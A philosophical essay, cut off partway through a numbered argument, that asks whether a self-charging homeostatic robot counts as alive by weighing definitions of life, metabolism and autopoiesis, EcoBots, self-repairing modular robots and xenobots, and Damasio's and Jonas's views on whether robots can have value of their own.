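### Definitions by regulation and feedback

A definition based on regulation seems more likely to include a homeostatic robot. Korzeniewski defines a living individual as "a system of inferior negative feedbacks subordinated to a superior positive feedback". The negative feedbacks are the regulatory loops that maintain the individual. One of his examples closely resembles our robot's behaviour. When an animal has used up its fat and sugar reserves, the shortage makes it more active and it looks for food.

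The superior positive feedback is reproduction. In positive feedback, an increase leads to further increase. If each pair of rabbits produces four young and then dies, two rabbits become four, then eight, then sixteen. Real populations soon run out of food or space, so Korzeniewski requires only a *potential* for expansion. In his view, all an organism's regulatory loops ultimately serve to produce more organisms with the same loops.

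The robot has the negative feedbacks, but Korzeniewski doesn't think they are enough, because thermostats and robots in general have them too. Our robot's feedback loops keep it running but don't help produce more robots. The factory may build more if this model sells well, but the buyers and the factory do that work. If the robot gathered parts and assembled working copies of itself, and the copies' loops in turn served to make more copies, it would satisfy the definition without containing any cells. The mule is again a difficult case, because its regulatory loops don't seem to serve any reproduction.

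Some of the definitions in *What Lives?* require regulation but not reproduction. Francis Heylighen defines a living system as a self-maintaining network of processes that acts to compensate for changes that would otherwise threaten its self-maintenance. The robot compensates for such a change when it drives to its charger. It is less clear whether the robot is self-maintaining, because it keeps its processes supplied with power but does nothing about its worn tyres. Mark Solms requires a system to strive to maintain its own existence "in a thoroughgoing manner", and a machine that regulates two variables while the rest of it decays hardly meets that condition.

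David Ackley's definition of life, "any machine that works to preserve its patterns", includes the robot most easily. The robot works to preserve its patterns of activity, which would stop if the battery ran out. But the definition may include too much, because it also covers a computer that checks its files for errors and restores damaged ones from a backup.

### Living Systems Theory

The American scientist James Grier Miller developed Living Systems Theory in the 1970s to describe cells, organisms, companies and societies in the same terms. The later version lists twenty subsystems that process matter, energy or information. The robot has many of them. Its charging socket takes in energy, its battery stores it, its wires distribute it, and its casing forms a boundary. Its gauges sense its internal state, its memory stores what it has learned, and its controller makes decisions.

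In the chapter *Are Robots Alive?* (2019), David Levy finds that ordinary lists of criteria for life are so numerous and so different that they create confusion. He uses Living Systems Theory, which doesn't rely on traditional biological considerations, and concludes that if the theory is correct, robots may be alive.

Counting our robot as alive under Miller's theory would require two concessions. First, the robot can't make materials for its own growth and repair or reproduce itself, so it would have to rely on other systems for these functions. Miller allowed such dependence, as when a parasite relies on its host, so a technician and a factory might fill the gaps. Second, we would have to drop Miller's expectation that living systems consist largely of proteins and other organic compounds in water. Even then, the robot would be alive in the same sense as a company or a nation, which tells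 us little about whether it resembles a dog.

### The verdicts compared

| Definition | What it requires | Is the robot alive? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boden's list | Self-organisation and the properties that belong to it | No | Designers imposed its order |
| Koshland's list, as Koh and Ling apply it | Seven conditions, including a program, energy use and regeneration | No, but nearly | It can't regenerate any part of itself |
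| Gánti's absolute criteria | Unity, metabolism, stability, information and control | No | It doesn't convert matter into its own body |
| Family resemblance, from Abbott and Persson | Enough overall similarity to known living things | Probably not | It meets about as few criteria as a virus |
| NASA's definition | A self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution | No | It has no offspring |
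| Lander's definition | Automatic control that natural selection produced | No | Engineers produced its control |
| Korzeniewski's definition | Negative feedbacks that serve reproduction | No | Its feedbacks don't serve reproduction |
| Heylighen's definition | A network that acts to preserve its self-maintenance | Unclear | It maintains its power supply but not its parts |
| Ackley's definition | A machine that works to preserve its patterns | Yes | It acts to keep its own activity going |
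| Living Systems Theory, as Levy uses it | Subsystems that process matter, energy and information | Possibly | Other systems may supply what it lacks, and it needn't be organic |

### What collections of definitions show

To map how experts disagree, Bender and colleagues emailed researchers in biology, physics, computer science and other fields. They asked each to define life in no more than about three sentences, or to argue that nobody can. The 68 people who responded worked in 14 countries, and 41 of these people were in the United States. Two respondents also co-wrote the study.

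The researchers then had three large language models compare every pair of definitions and score their agreement from −1 (fundamentally opposed) to 1 (fully aligned). They averaged the 18 scores for each pair, six from each model. An algorithm turned the averages into distances and grouped the definitions that were close together.

The 68 definitions fell into eight clusters, but two of these contained 45 of the definitions (66%). The definitions in one cluster describe living things as autonomous agents that process information and pursue goals. Those in the other describe living things as self-organising systems that use a flow of energy to stay far from equilibrium. Bender and colleagues see this concentration as a sign of emerging consensus.

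The evidence for a consensus is weak. The researchers chose the respondents by hand and say that the sample isn't representative. The number of clusters also varied by language model, with seven from one model's scores and eleven from each of the other two. All three models agreed on whether to group a pair of definitions together only 53.7% of the time.

People in the same cluster can also disagree about robots, as Theodore Pavlic and Timothy Jackson do in the energy-flow cluster. Pavlic writes that robots can be extensions of life that people understandably mistake for life itself. Jackson considers tools and machines internal to the lineage of life, as things organisms produce. On his view, a robot belongs to life somewhat as a spider's web does, but that doesn't make it a living individual.

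Whether most definitions of life exclude our robot depends heavily on whose definitions we count. Koh and Ling describe how Edward Trifonov looked for what 123 published definitions had in common and arrived at "self-reproduction with variations", which would exclude the robot. In the newer sample of Bender and colleagues, only 14 of the 68 respondents appear in the category for reproduction, evolution and heredity, and many of the definitions don't mention reproduction at all.

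In *Defining Life* (Kofman, Adami and colleagues, 2026), 32 of the original respondents continued the exchange, but they still disagreed about the definition and about whether one is possible or useful. Biologists also disagree about whether viruses are alive, despite having studied them for over a century. When Abbott informally asked 40 biologists at Lund University, they split almost exactly in half.

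### Is it futile or too early to define life?

The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks defining life is either impossible or pointless. If "life" is an everyday concept, it probably has no strict definition, because people sort things by how much they resemble typical examples. If it is a scientific concept, scientists in different fields will define it differently for their own purposes, and there is no basis for calling one of those definitions the right one. An evolutionary biologist may care most about heredity, and a researcher looking for microbes on Mars may care most about chemistry.

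In response to a related argument that even a simple word like "dog" has too many exceptions to define, *Life's mechanism* (2020) argues that a long-winded definition can still pick out dogs and exclude grey wolves with a high degree of confidence. So a definition can be clumsy and still work. But we can check a definition of "dog" against wolves because we already agree that wolves aren't dogs. We don't agree on whether these robots are alive, so we can't use them to check a definition of life.

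Carol Cleland, also a philosopher, thinks it is too early to define life. She and the astronomer Christopher Chyba compare the attempt to defining water before anyone knew about molecules. People could list water's properties, such as being clear and liquid, but they couldn't know that it was H₂O. Similarly, all known life shares a single origin, so we can't tell which of its features are essential and which are accidents of its history on Earth. Cleland recommends that scientists study anomalies, cases that don't fit our expectations, until they can build a general theory of life.

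Abbott and Persson reply that we can't wait to find other forms of life before defining it, because we would need a definition to recognise them. Ball likewise says in *Find life on other planets?* that if we found something like a microbe with a completely different chemistry, we couldn't be sure that it qualified as life. Abbott and Persson add that autonomous robots and synthetic cells may soon raise practical problems, and that a definition shared with experts would help the public and policymakers.

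We may not need to decide whether a robot like ours is alive to make practical decisions about it. An engineer who wants to know whether the robot will survive a month alone needs to know whether it can repair itself, and a regulator worried about robots spreading out of control needs to know whether they can reproduce, but neither has to settle whether the robot is alive. Biologists already work this way with species. Abbott and Persson note that lions and tigers can interbreed in captivity, which matters to someone studying how genetic incompatibilities evolve but not to someone studying how each animal will cope with climate change.

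Machery is therefore probably right that no single definition will settle whether the robot is alive, and Cleland may be right that a future theory will change how we classify it. The existing definitions are still useful because they identify properties that the robot has or lacks, and we can ask why each of those properties would matter.

### What homeostasis contributes

Homeostasis looks like an excellent test of life if we consider only natural things. In one analysis, Abbott and Persson classed viruses, sperm and other ambiguous cases as non-living. Homeostasis then had a correlation of 1.00 with their classification, and homeostasis and feeding together predicted all 32 cases correctly. Reproduction, defined loosely as being able to reproduce even with help from something else, had a correlation of only 0.275.

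But their non-living entities included nothing engineered to regulate itself. If we add our robot and score it as homeostatic but not alive, the correlation falls to about 0.94, and each further machine of this kind would lower it again. Homeostasis also drops out of the five best predictors if we class all the ambiguous cases as living.

The definitions in *What Lives?* follow a similar pattern. Many respondents mention self-maintenance or regulation, but only two of the 68 use the word "homeostasis". Larissa Albantakis includes it among examples of processes that a definition might combine, and Pavlic lists it among features that he thinks matter because they help living things produce novelty.

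Many definitions of life therefore include homeostasis, but few people treat it as sufficient. Most definitions that exclude our robot do so because it doesn't reproduce or doesn't make and maintain its own body. The first reason is doubtful, because an individual such as a mule can be alive without being able to reproduce. The second is stronger, because a mule continually rebuilds its body from what it eats, while the robot wears out until someone replaces its parts.

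## Is metabolism what these robots lack, and does any machine have it?

A mule builds and repairs its body from the hay it eats. Our robot uses electricity to move, but it doesn't rebuild its tyres as they wear down. Whether the robot lacks metabolism depends on what the word covers. Metabolism is the obvious name for what the mule does and the robot doesn't, but some people would also use it for taking in, storing and using energy, which the robot does too.

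### Three senses of metabolism

Boden distinguishes three senses of metabolism. The weakest is dependence on energy as a condition for existing and continuing to exist. A candle flame fits this sense better than the robot does, because the flame ceases to exist when the wax runs out, while a robot with a flat battery stops operating but remains intact.

A more demanding sense of metabolism requires an individual store of energy, which the system uses to power its behaviour. When the store runs out and the system can't refill it, the behaviour stops and the system dies. Programmers have long simulated this. In a 1968 program, a virtual rat had to choose between seeking warmth and seeking food. Some later programs give a creature separate energy allowances for different activities, so it may have enough left to mate but not to fight. These allowances are only numbers, though, and the real energy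 comes from the computer's plug or battery. A robot's own battery is a real store. Boden therefore accepts that robots like Walter's tortoises metabolise in this sense, and that anyone who requires no more of metabolism could call them alive.

Our robot also qualifies, because it has its own energy supply, uses it to power what it does, and even budgets it. Suppose its battery holds 50 watt-hours, and it stops cleaning when 10 remain because it may need 8 to reach the charger.

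Boden objects that no biologist means this by metabolism, because it assumes that the body already exists. Biologists want to know how a living body comes to exist and what keeps it going until it dies. Metabolism in the full sense therefore means using and budgeting matter and energy to build and maintain the body as well as to act.

In organisms, this takes a lot of chemistry. Ororbia and Friston divide it into catabolism, which breaks material down and releases energy, and anabolism, which uses energy to make material. The mule breaks down hay and uses some of what it gets to make muscle. Organisms also store energy. Boden explains that one that collected energy only when it needed it would be as vulnerable as a computer in a power cut, so being able to store even a small surplus would be a great advantage. Organisms convert what they collect into a few substances, such as ATP, that can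 power many different processes. They also have to neutralise or excrete the waste.

The robot has nothing like this. It uses its 50 watt-hours to run its motors, sensors and computer, not to make rubber for its tyres. It comes closest to maintaining itself when it slows down because its motors are overheating. This protects its body and delays wear, but doesn't prevent it, and the robot can't replace the material it loses. The self-healing circuits that interested Man and Damasio would go slightly further by closing cuts, though in material that someone else had made.

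Boden even says that such robots don't have bodies, since she reserves the word for what a metabolism creates and maintains. She likewise holds that an artificial hand is not strictly alive, however well its owner controls it, because the owner's metabolism neither built nor maintains it. We can keep the ordinary use of "body" and still accept her distinction.

A spore frozen for centuries may have stopped metabolising completely, but Boden doesn't count it as dead if it could start again in suitable conditions. So the robot with a flat battery isn't disqualified from being alive just because it has stopped. It differs from the spore because, when someone charges it, it goes back to cleaning the floor rather than to maintaining itself.

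### Autopoiesis and Zeleny's membrane

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a similar idea, which they called *autopoiesis*, meaning "self-making". A system is autopoietic if its processes continually produce the components and boundary that sustain those processes. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules together so the reactions can continue.

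Maturana and Varela treat autopoiesis as a special case of homeostasis. A thermostat keeps one quantity steady, while an autopoietic system keeps its own organisation steady as its matter changes. Our robot keeps its charge and motor temperature within limits, but none of its processes produces the robot itself.

Milan Zeleny's computer model of 1977, which Boden describes in detail, shows how a system could make its own boundary. The model is a grid containing units of raw material (the substrate), a few catalysts, and links, which are the building blocks of a membrane. Zeleny doesn't identify any of these with real chemicals. These components move and interact partly by chance, following about twenty rules.

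A catalyst turns two units of substrate into one free link, leaving an empty space. Free links can bond into chains, but only outside the catalyst's immediate neighbourhood. Eventually a chain closes on itself and forms a membrane around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the membrane, but catalysts and free links can't, so the catalyst keeps receiving substrate and the links it makes stay inside.

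Any link can also disintegrate into two units of substrate. If this leaves a gap in the membrane, free links can fill it or the chains on either side can bond again. Suppose a membrane has 20 links and loses one every 10 steps. After 200 steps, it has lost as many links as it contains. Those links broke down into 40 units of substrate, the same amount needed to replace them. The membrane persists, though it may have few of its original links left.

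The process is circular. The catalyst is needed to make links, the links form the membrane, and the membrane keeps the catalyst from drifting away. But none of the rules that Boden describes makes new catalyst, so the model's most important component has to be there from the start.

Neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela thought the model was alive. For Maturana and Varela, a system is living if and only if it is autopoietic "in the physical space". They need this condition because their abstract definition also fits things that aren't organisms. A company may fit it, since it recruits and trains people who go on to recruit and train others, and it decides who belongs to it.

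The condition has a justification beyond excluding awkward cases. Zeleny's model only represents the problem of self-maintenance that a cell actually has. The links in the model disintegrate because a rule makes them, and if Zeleny deleted that rule, a finished membrane would last without any repair. Nobody can do the same for a cell, because its molecules break down whether or not anyone wants them to.

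Maturana and Varela thought people could in principle design and make a living system, and might already have done so without realising. Zeleny expected scientists to do this by creating conditions in which biochemical systems form themselves, rather than by assembling them molecule by molecule.

### Where autopoiesis and metabolism differ

Our robot fails both tests, so the choice between them doesn't matter in its case. The tests can have different results in other cases, mainly because autopoiesis requires a system to make its own boundary. If a biochemist got a cell's metabolic reactions to run in a test tube, they would not form an autopoietic system, because the glass would be holding them together. Few people would call the contents of the tube alive, so autopoiesis is a better test here than a bare list of reactions. But Boden's full sense of metabolism can also exclude the tube's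 contents, because it requires the reactions to build and maintain a body.

The two tests also give different results for frozen spores. Maturana and Varela hold that a system that loses its autopoiesis disintegrates and dies, so autopoiesis can't stop and then restart in the same living system. If a spore's chemistry really stops, they would have to say that the spore died and that something living later appeared in its place. Boden's view that the spore was in suspended animation is much more natural.

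Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, raises a further objection to autopoiesis. Most theories of the origin of life hold that it emerged gradually, so there must have been half-living things, but a system cannot be half autopoietic. The objection is weakened by the fact that a gradual process can lead to a sharp threshold. People who join hands one after another form a ring gradually, but at each moment the ring is either closed or open. Maturana and Varela still have to explain why everything short of the threshold is simply non-living, including a membrane that is one link from closing.

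Rennard also offers Bénard cells as a counterexample. These are patterns of circulating currents that form in a thin layer of liquid when it is heated enough from below. He says they are autopoietic in physical space and obviously not alive. But the currents don't produce the liquid's molecules, which were there before the heating began, and they build no membrane. On a strict reading of the definition, they aren't autopoietic, so the counterexample fails.

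Boden prefers to talk about metabolism, partly because Maturana and Varela count all living things, even oak trees, as cognitive systems. She thinks we can describe how an oak fits its surroundings without crediting it with knowledge, and the comparison with robots does not require us to credit it with any.

### Langton, Ray and life inside a computer

Both tests rule out strong artificial life, the thesis that purely virtual creatures in a computer could be alive. Christopher Langton, who helped found the field of artificial life, hoped researchers would build virtual models so lifelike that they would stop being models of life and become examples of it.

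Tom Ray, a tropical botanist, thought he had created new forms of life in a program called Tierra. Its "creatures" are strings of computer code that copy themselves, with occasional mutations. Rennard explains that the computer's instructions play the role of matter, processing time the role of energy, and memory the role of space. Some strings lost the instructions for copying but survived by using their neighbours'. These parasites did well because they were shorter, so more copies fit in memory.

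Langton and Ray base their defence on functionalism, the view that something is alive (or a mind) because of how it is organised and what it does, whatever it is made of. Self-organisation, reproduction and evolution are all abstract in this way, so copying computer code counts as copying just as copying DNA does. Metabolism is the only property on the usual list that seems to involve energy, and Langton and Ray reply that virtual creatures need energy too, since unplugging the computers would destroy the creatures and their world.

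Boden agrees that this shows dependence on energy, the weakest sense of metabolism, but not metabolism in the full sense. Her example is the computer game *Creatures*, whose characters, called norns, have a simulated biochemistry of 255 chemicals, with reactions that represent digestion, poisoning and antibody production. This model is far more detailed than Tierra, but the computer contains no glucose, and nothing a norn eats becomes part of the chips that run it.

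Steen Rasmussen, by contrast, argued that life is possible in a computer. As Rennard sets out the argument, a universal computer can simulate any physical process, life is a physical process, and we have criteria for telling the living from the non-living. Even if true, these premises establish only that a computer can *simulate* life. To conclude that the simulation is alive, Rasmussen also needs the premise that simulating this process is a way of carrying it out.

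Simulating some processes also carries them out. A computer that simulates adding two numbers really does add them. This isn't true of transport. Rennard uses means of transport to illustrate functionalism, since cars, planes and roller skates all qualify despite their different construction. But a car in a racing game doesn't take anyone anywhere. The question is whether life is more like addition or transport. Metabolism in the full sense is clearly like transport, because it moves and transforms actual matter.

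Rasmussen can reply that the car in the game does carry its virtual driver to a virtual office. He also argues that a creature's simulated world is as real for the creature as ours is for us, and that the two worlds have the same status. If so, a norn's virtual food really nourishes its virtual body. But "real for the creature" makes sense only if the creature is someone for whom things can be real, and assuming that about a norn comes close to assuming that it is alive.

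### Does Boden's answer beg the question?

Boden considers an opponent who proposes removing metabolism from the criteria for life, on the grounds that scientists revise their concepts. Many biologists want to add evolution to the criteria, against everyday intuition, and Langton hoped to add a numerical measure of order and novelty. The opponent argues that if scientists can add properties, they can also remove one.

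She answers that the cases differ. Evolution at least has its explanatory importance in its favour, but nothing comparable supports dropping metabolism. Progress in biochemistry has only made metabolism look more important. The only motive for dropping it is a functionalist account of life, which assumes what its defenders are supposed to prove.

Boden is right that functionalists can't use their own theory as independent evidence that virtual creatures could be alive. When they say that life is only abstract organisation, they assume that building a material body isn't part of being alive, which is the point in dispute.

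But Cleland's point about the single origin of known life is a problem for her appeal to science. Biochemists would have found metabolism throughout life on Earth even if it were essential only to the kind of life that happened to arise here.

Viruses give another reason to doubt that metabolism is necessary for life, one that doesn't depend on functionalism or any view about computers. A virus has no metabolism of its own and relies on that of the cell it infects, yet about half of the biologists Abbott questioned were willing to call viruses alive. Boden could say that those biologists are mistaken, and viruses are too controversial to refute her.

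Her best argument comes from physics. Everything material tends towards disorder, so a complex body persists only if something keeps putting it back in order. This doesn't depend on the history of life on Earth, and it would apply to an organism with a completely different chemistry. But it applies only to things with bodies. As an argument against virtual life it begs the question, because a functionalist who thinks life needs no body in this sense can accept it without changing their view.

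The argument is more relevant to robots, because they are material things that wear out, but it still falls short of a proof. A steel frame can last for decades without being rebuilt, so a robot can put off the rebuilding that a mule has to do every hour. We can conclude that self-organised bodies as fragile as organisms need metabolism, and that a durable machine can get by for a long time without it. The physics doesn't settle whether such a machine could be alive.

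Langton's functionalism is also more compatible with metabolism than the debate suggests. He described life as "a property of the organization of matter", whatever the matter is. Making one's own parts is one way of organising matter, so a functionalist can require metabolism in the full sense and still allow that steel or silicon might do it. Boden herself leaves room for robots with an exotic biochemistry, which need not be based on carbon. For a functionalist who requires metabolism, the question about robots becomes the empirical one of whether anyone has built a machine that makes and maintains its own body.

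### The EcoBots: digestion by bacteria

The EcoBots, from a group in Bristol, come closest to eating. They run on microbial fuel cells, which divert some of the energy that bacteria get from food. As the bacteria break the food down, they release electrons, some of which reach an electrode and flow through a circuit as a current. Protons cross a membrane to the other half of the fuel cell, where they combine with oxygen and the returning electrons to form water.

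EcoBot-I ran on sugar. Its successor, EcoBot-II, could use unrefined food, and in *Artificial symbiosis*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues describe feeding it flies. The robot weighed 780 grams and carried eight fuel cells containing bacteria from sewage sludge. The researchers first ran the cells down, typically for 24 hours, so that the energy would come from the flies and not from leftover nutrients. Then they put one fly in each cell.

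The current was too weak to drive the motors continuously, so the robot stored it. About every 14 minutes, it had enough to move towards a light for two or three seconds, covering two or three centimetres. It also measured the temperature and transmitted the reading by radio. It took six hours to cover 50 centimetres. In longer runs, it kept going for an average of 11 days on eight flies and covered about two metres.

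EcoBot-II needed people for almost everything except moving and reporting the temperature. The researchers fed it flies and, for the first five days of the long runs, moistened its electrodes by hand once a day. It also could not get rid of waste. For such reasons, the review *Microbial fuel cells* concludes that the first two EcoBots did not demonstrate self-sustainability.

EcoBot-III came closer to having a metabolism. *Self-sustaining robot has an artificial gut (w/ Video)* (Edwards, 2010) describes a robot with 48 fuel cells in two tiers. It drove to a dispenser and took in partly processed sewage, along with water to replace what had evaporated. Undigested matter drained into a trough, and a pump recirculated it. Every 24 hours, a second pump, which squeezed a tube as the colon does, pushed the waste into a litter tray. The robot used only about 1% of the energy in its food.

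Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) report in *EcoBot-III* that the robot ran for seven days, until a mechanical failure required human intervention. It could take in food and water, digest the food and expel the waste, but none of this helped when a part of its body failed.

The metabolism in EcoBot-III belongs to its bacteria, which use the food to maintain themselves and to make more bacteria, while the robot gets an electric current. The title of Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues' paper on the earlier *EcoBot-II* describes that robot as an artificial agent with a natural metabolism. The metabolism is natural, but there too it belongs to the bacteria.

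A cow is alive even though it relies on gut microbes to digest grass. It absorbs what the microbes produce and builds its own tissue from it. EcoBot-III takes only electrons from its bacteria, and it can't use electrons to replace a worn pump. *Research Trends and Future Perspectives in Marine Biomimicking Robotics* denies that such fuel cells are equivalent to metabolism for a different reason, which is that they aren't spread throughout the robot's structure. But putting a fuel cell in every joint wouldn't help much, because it would improve the robot's power supply without enabling it to repair worn joints.

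*Microbial Fuel Cell Based Thermosensor for Robotic Applications* describes a long-term plan for a living "bio-robotic organism", between a mouse and a rat in size, whose biological component would supply the energy for self-maintenance. EcoBot-III has already shown that supplying the energy is possible, but self-maintenance also needs something that uses the energy to make repairs.

### Robots that take in parts from other robots

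Unlike the EcoBots, which take in food but can't repair themselves, the modules built by a team at Columbia University can repair themselves but can't take in food. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) complain that robots' bodies are closed systems, unable to take in material to grow or heal. They define robot metabolism by two conditions. The robot must grow without active physical help from anything except robots made of the same components, and it may receive only energy and material from outside, with the material in the form of robots or robot parts.

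Their module, the Truss Link, is a 280-gram bar with a magnetic connector at each end. It can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, three links formed a triangle and three others formed a star. The two then combined into a flat shape, which crawled off a ledge and folded itself against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick. With the stick, it took shorter steps, but it took one every 16 seconds instead of every 36 and went down a slope about 66% faster.

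The links can also replace a failed part. When a link's battery runs too low, the link contracts and lets go. Wyder and colleagues compare this to programmed cell death in animals. In their demonstration, a tetrahedron attached itself to a fresh link, shed its old walking stick, toppled twice to get into position, and picked up the replacement.

These robots depended on people more than the word "metabolism" suggests. An operator controlled the links from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. Folding the tetrahedron was especially hard. Over 37 attempts, the researchers adjusted the course while the operator learned to steer, and the first success came on the sixth try after the last adjustment. This may technically meet their first condition, which rules out only *physical* help. But Boden requires the autonomous use of matter and energy, and a person decided which link the robot took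 in and when.

To see what the links might do without an operator, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, using random commands. The flat shape appeared in 44.3% of the runs, but the tetrahedron never did. They argue that a tetrahedron would have appeared with enough runs, because the operator had made one, and that the links could therefore grow even by acting at random. The operator's success shows that a suitable sequence of commands exists, but not that random commands would produce one before the batteries ran out.

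A better controller could solve these problems, but the robot would still take in finished parts. Each link contains motors, a microcontroller and batteries, and the researchers bought its materials off the shelf for more than $200. The robot can swap a dead link for a working one, but it can't make a link or even repair a motor inside one. If the supply of links stopped, every robot would eventually run out of replacements.

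Wyder and colleagues could answer that organisms also use ready-made parts. They compare their modules to the 20 or so amino acids from which living things build proteins. The comparison partly holds, because people can't make nine of those amino acids and have to get them from food, and a tetrahedron, like a protein, can do things that its separate parts can't. But when a protein in one of your cells breaks down, the cell makes another from smaller molecules. A Truss Link is already a small working robot, so picking one up is more like receiving a transplant than digesting a meal. The robot doesn't meet the standard of autopoiesis, because it produces neither its components nor a boundary.

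Other machines can print almost all of their own parts, such as the rapid prototyping machines mentioned in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (Bongard and Levin, 2021). A printer that detected a worn gear, printed a new one and fitted it would come closer to metabolism in the full sense than a robot that found a spare gear on the floor. However, printing parts for a second printer is closer to reproduction than to maintenance, and a printer that can't replace its own parts wears out as our robot does.

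A robot that melted down scrap and made all its own replacement parts, including those for its furnace, would be using matter and energy to build and maintain its own body. I see no reason beyond the usual meaning of the word to deny that it metabolises. Boden says that metabolism in the full sense necessarily involves biochemistry, because an organism has to synthesise the new molecules that make it up. This holds for bodies whose parts are molecules, but a robot whose parts are gears can make a new gear without making a new kind of molecule.

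### Xenobots, anthrobots and the living whole

Researchers have also made robots entirely out of living cells. The first xenobots consisted of skin and heart-muscle cells from frog embryos. They were less than a millimetre wide, and the contractions of the heart cells pushed them along. Their shapes came from artificial evolution, so Bongard and Levin count such synthetic organisms among the things engineers can now evolve instead of designing by hand. Later xenobots had only skin cells and swam with cilia, the tiny beating hairs on the cells' surface. Anthrobots are similar clumps that grow from human airway cells. Xenobots typically last about a week on the yolk already in their cells, and anthrobots can survive for several weeks in the laboratory.

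Every cell in a xenobot metabolises in the full sense, but it doesn't follow that the xenobot is alive as a whole. EcoBot-III contains billions of living bacteria and, if what we have said about it is right, isn't alive as a whole. Some of a person's skin cells stay alive for hours after the person dies. Conversely, someone with a pacemaker contains a machine and is no less alive for it.

Whether a robot with living parts is alive as a whole depends on whether those parts maintain the whole robot. The bacteria in EcoBot-III maintain only themselves and give the motors and pumps nothing but power. A xenobot's body is made entirely of cells, so by maintaining themselves the cells maintain the robot. They also hold together as a unit and can close a cut in the xenobot's side. This is a good case for calling a xenobot alive as a whole, but not a conclusive one, since a sheet of skin cells in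 a dish also maintains itself and we would hesitate to call it an organism.

Xenobots depend heavily on people and on frogs. They can't feed, so they die when their yolk runs out unless someone supplies nutrients. But adult mayflies don't feed either, and they are certainly alive while their reserves last. The dependence on frogs is more significant, because the designers chose only how to arrange living frog cells, and no one designed the chemistry that keeps a xenobot going.

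Whether a xenobot is a machine with a metabolism therefore depends on what we call a machine. Bongard and Levin define a machine as a device whose construction follows rational principles that make its behaviour predictable to some extent. They deny that a machine's material or origin separates it from living things. By their definition, a xenobot is a machine, so at least one kind of machine metabolises. This refutes the view that being designed rules out being alive. But it gives little reason to hope for a living robot made of metal and software, because the xenobot's makers started with the metabolism that such a robot would have to acquire.

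## Why do some hold that only living things have value of their own?

A robot with no metabolism can still run out of charge. Whether this is bad for the robot, and not just for its owner, depends partly on what we mean by "biological value".

### Two readings of "biological value"

If "biological" means "belonging to living things", then by definition only living things can have biological value, just as only creatures with teeth can have toothache. But a creature without teeth can still be in pain, and a machine that isn't alive might still have the same kind of value, even if the word "biological" doesn't apply to it.

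On the second reading, only a system's own survival matters, which leaves open whether a system that isn't alive could have biological value.

The value also has to be the system's own. Low oil is bad for a car because someone wants to drive it. If a film director wants the engine to seize on camera, low oil is good, and nothing about the car itself makes it bad. A weed seems different, because a drought is bad for it even if the gardener is delighted. People who think that only living things have value of their own need to explain this difference.

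### Damasio's account of value

In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), Damasio calls the state of living tissue within its optimal homeostatic range "the deepest origin of biological value and valuations" (quoted in Good Medicine, *Antonio Damasio's "Self comes to mind"*, 2011). On this view, water is valuable to a thirsty dog because it brings the dog's tissues back towards that range.

Damasio describes how a brain uses this value. Some parts of the brain detect how far the body's chemistry has departed from the range, which indicates how much the body needs something. Others trigger a correction and add incentives to make it. An animal whose brain can map its body's state may experience a large departure as pain and a return to the best part of the range as pleasure. But Damasio says that incentives can guide behaviour without a mind, and that consciousness makes an animal aware of a system of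 value that was already working.

In The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Damasio points out that the simplest creatures, such as the *Escherichia coli* bacteria in our bodies, regulate their lives with no nervous system. If value originates in the state of living tissue, a creature doesn't need a brain to have it.

A program can compute Keramati and Gutkin's *drive*, the distance between an agent's internal state and its set point, which closely resembles Damasio's measured departure from the homeostatic range. So Damasio has to base the difference between a dog and a simulated agent on what is measured, which in the dog is the state of living tissue, rather than on the measuring itself.

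But even if value began in living tissue, it doesn't follow that it can't occur elsewhere. Insects were the first animals to fly, but helicopters can fly too. Damasio needs a further reason to think that machines can't have the kind of value that began in living tissue.

He gives a reason in the book when he contrasts organisms with engineered machines. Every cell in an animal is alive and has to keep itself going, so each cell is at risk of dying, as is the whole animal. An airliner may regulate its cabin pressure and fuel flow very precisely, but its aluminium panels and cables are not alive.

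A dog has living parts and an airliner doesn't, but value can't depend on that in general. A bacterium is a single cell, and its parts are molecules that aren't alive. If value required living parts, bacteria would have no value. Damasio could reply that the cell is the basic unit of value and that animals have value because they are built from cells. That would exclude the airliner only if a machine can't itself be a basic unit in the way a bacterium is.

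### What Damasio said about robots in 2026

In Nautilus' September 2026 interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?*, Damasio said that robots are not living. People face hunger and thirst, but a robot's computer isn't at risk of dying "provided it has electricity". When asked whether a body would change this, he agreed that a robot is vulnerable, since anyone can disconnect it or destroy it with an axe, but said that human vulnerability is different. He explained that our bodies are born, grow, decline and die, while a robot has on and off switches that always work the same way.

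The interviewer was asking about consciousness, but the contrast also bears on whether anything can be good or bad for a robot. Two parts of the contrast are weak. A person is safe from starvation only while she has food, and a robot that has to find its own electricity can likewise run out.

Robots also decline, as their batteries hold less charge each year and their bearings wear. Damasio is right that a robot has nothing like growth, but it matters more that a dog's body repairs itself as it declines and our robot's doesn't.

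The interviewer then asked whether someone could program a vulnerability to decay into a humanoid robot. Damasio said it could be done, but that nobody knows enough about robots, and he repeated that they stop when someone turns off the energy. He didn't say whether a robot that really decayed would still have the wrong kind of vulnerability.

### Jonas's argument from precariousness

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason why vulnerability might matter to value. In *Life after Kant* (2002), Weber and Varela combined his account with autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela's theory that living things are systems that make themselves.

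One argument for this view starts from a problem in Immanuel Kant's philosophy. Kant described an organism as both cause and effect of itself, because its parts exist through one another and through the whole. He thought we can't help seeing purposes in organisms but can't know whether those purposes are really there. Hans Jonas replied that we are organisms ourselves and know from our own experience what it is to strive to stay alive. When we watch a bacterium swim away from a harmful chemical, we can recognise the same kind of striving.

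Jonas also traced the striving to an organism's need to keep exchanging its matter. An organism dies if the exchange stops, whereas a stone remains the same stone by keeping the same matter. He described organisms as "things whose existence is their own achievement".

We can set out the argument in seven steps:

1. An organism continues to exist only because its own activity keeps renewing it.
2. If a thing continues to exist only because its own activity keeps renewing it, then continuing to exist is an end that the thing itself has.
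3. If a thing has an end of its own, whatever helps it towards that end is good for it, and whatever hinders it is bad for it.
4. So things can be good or bad for an organism itself.
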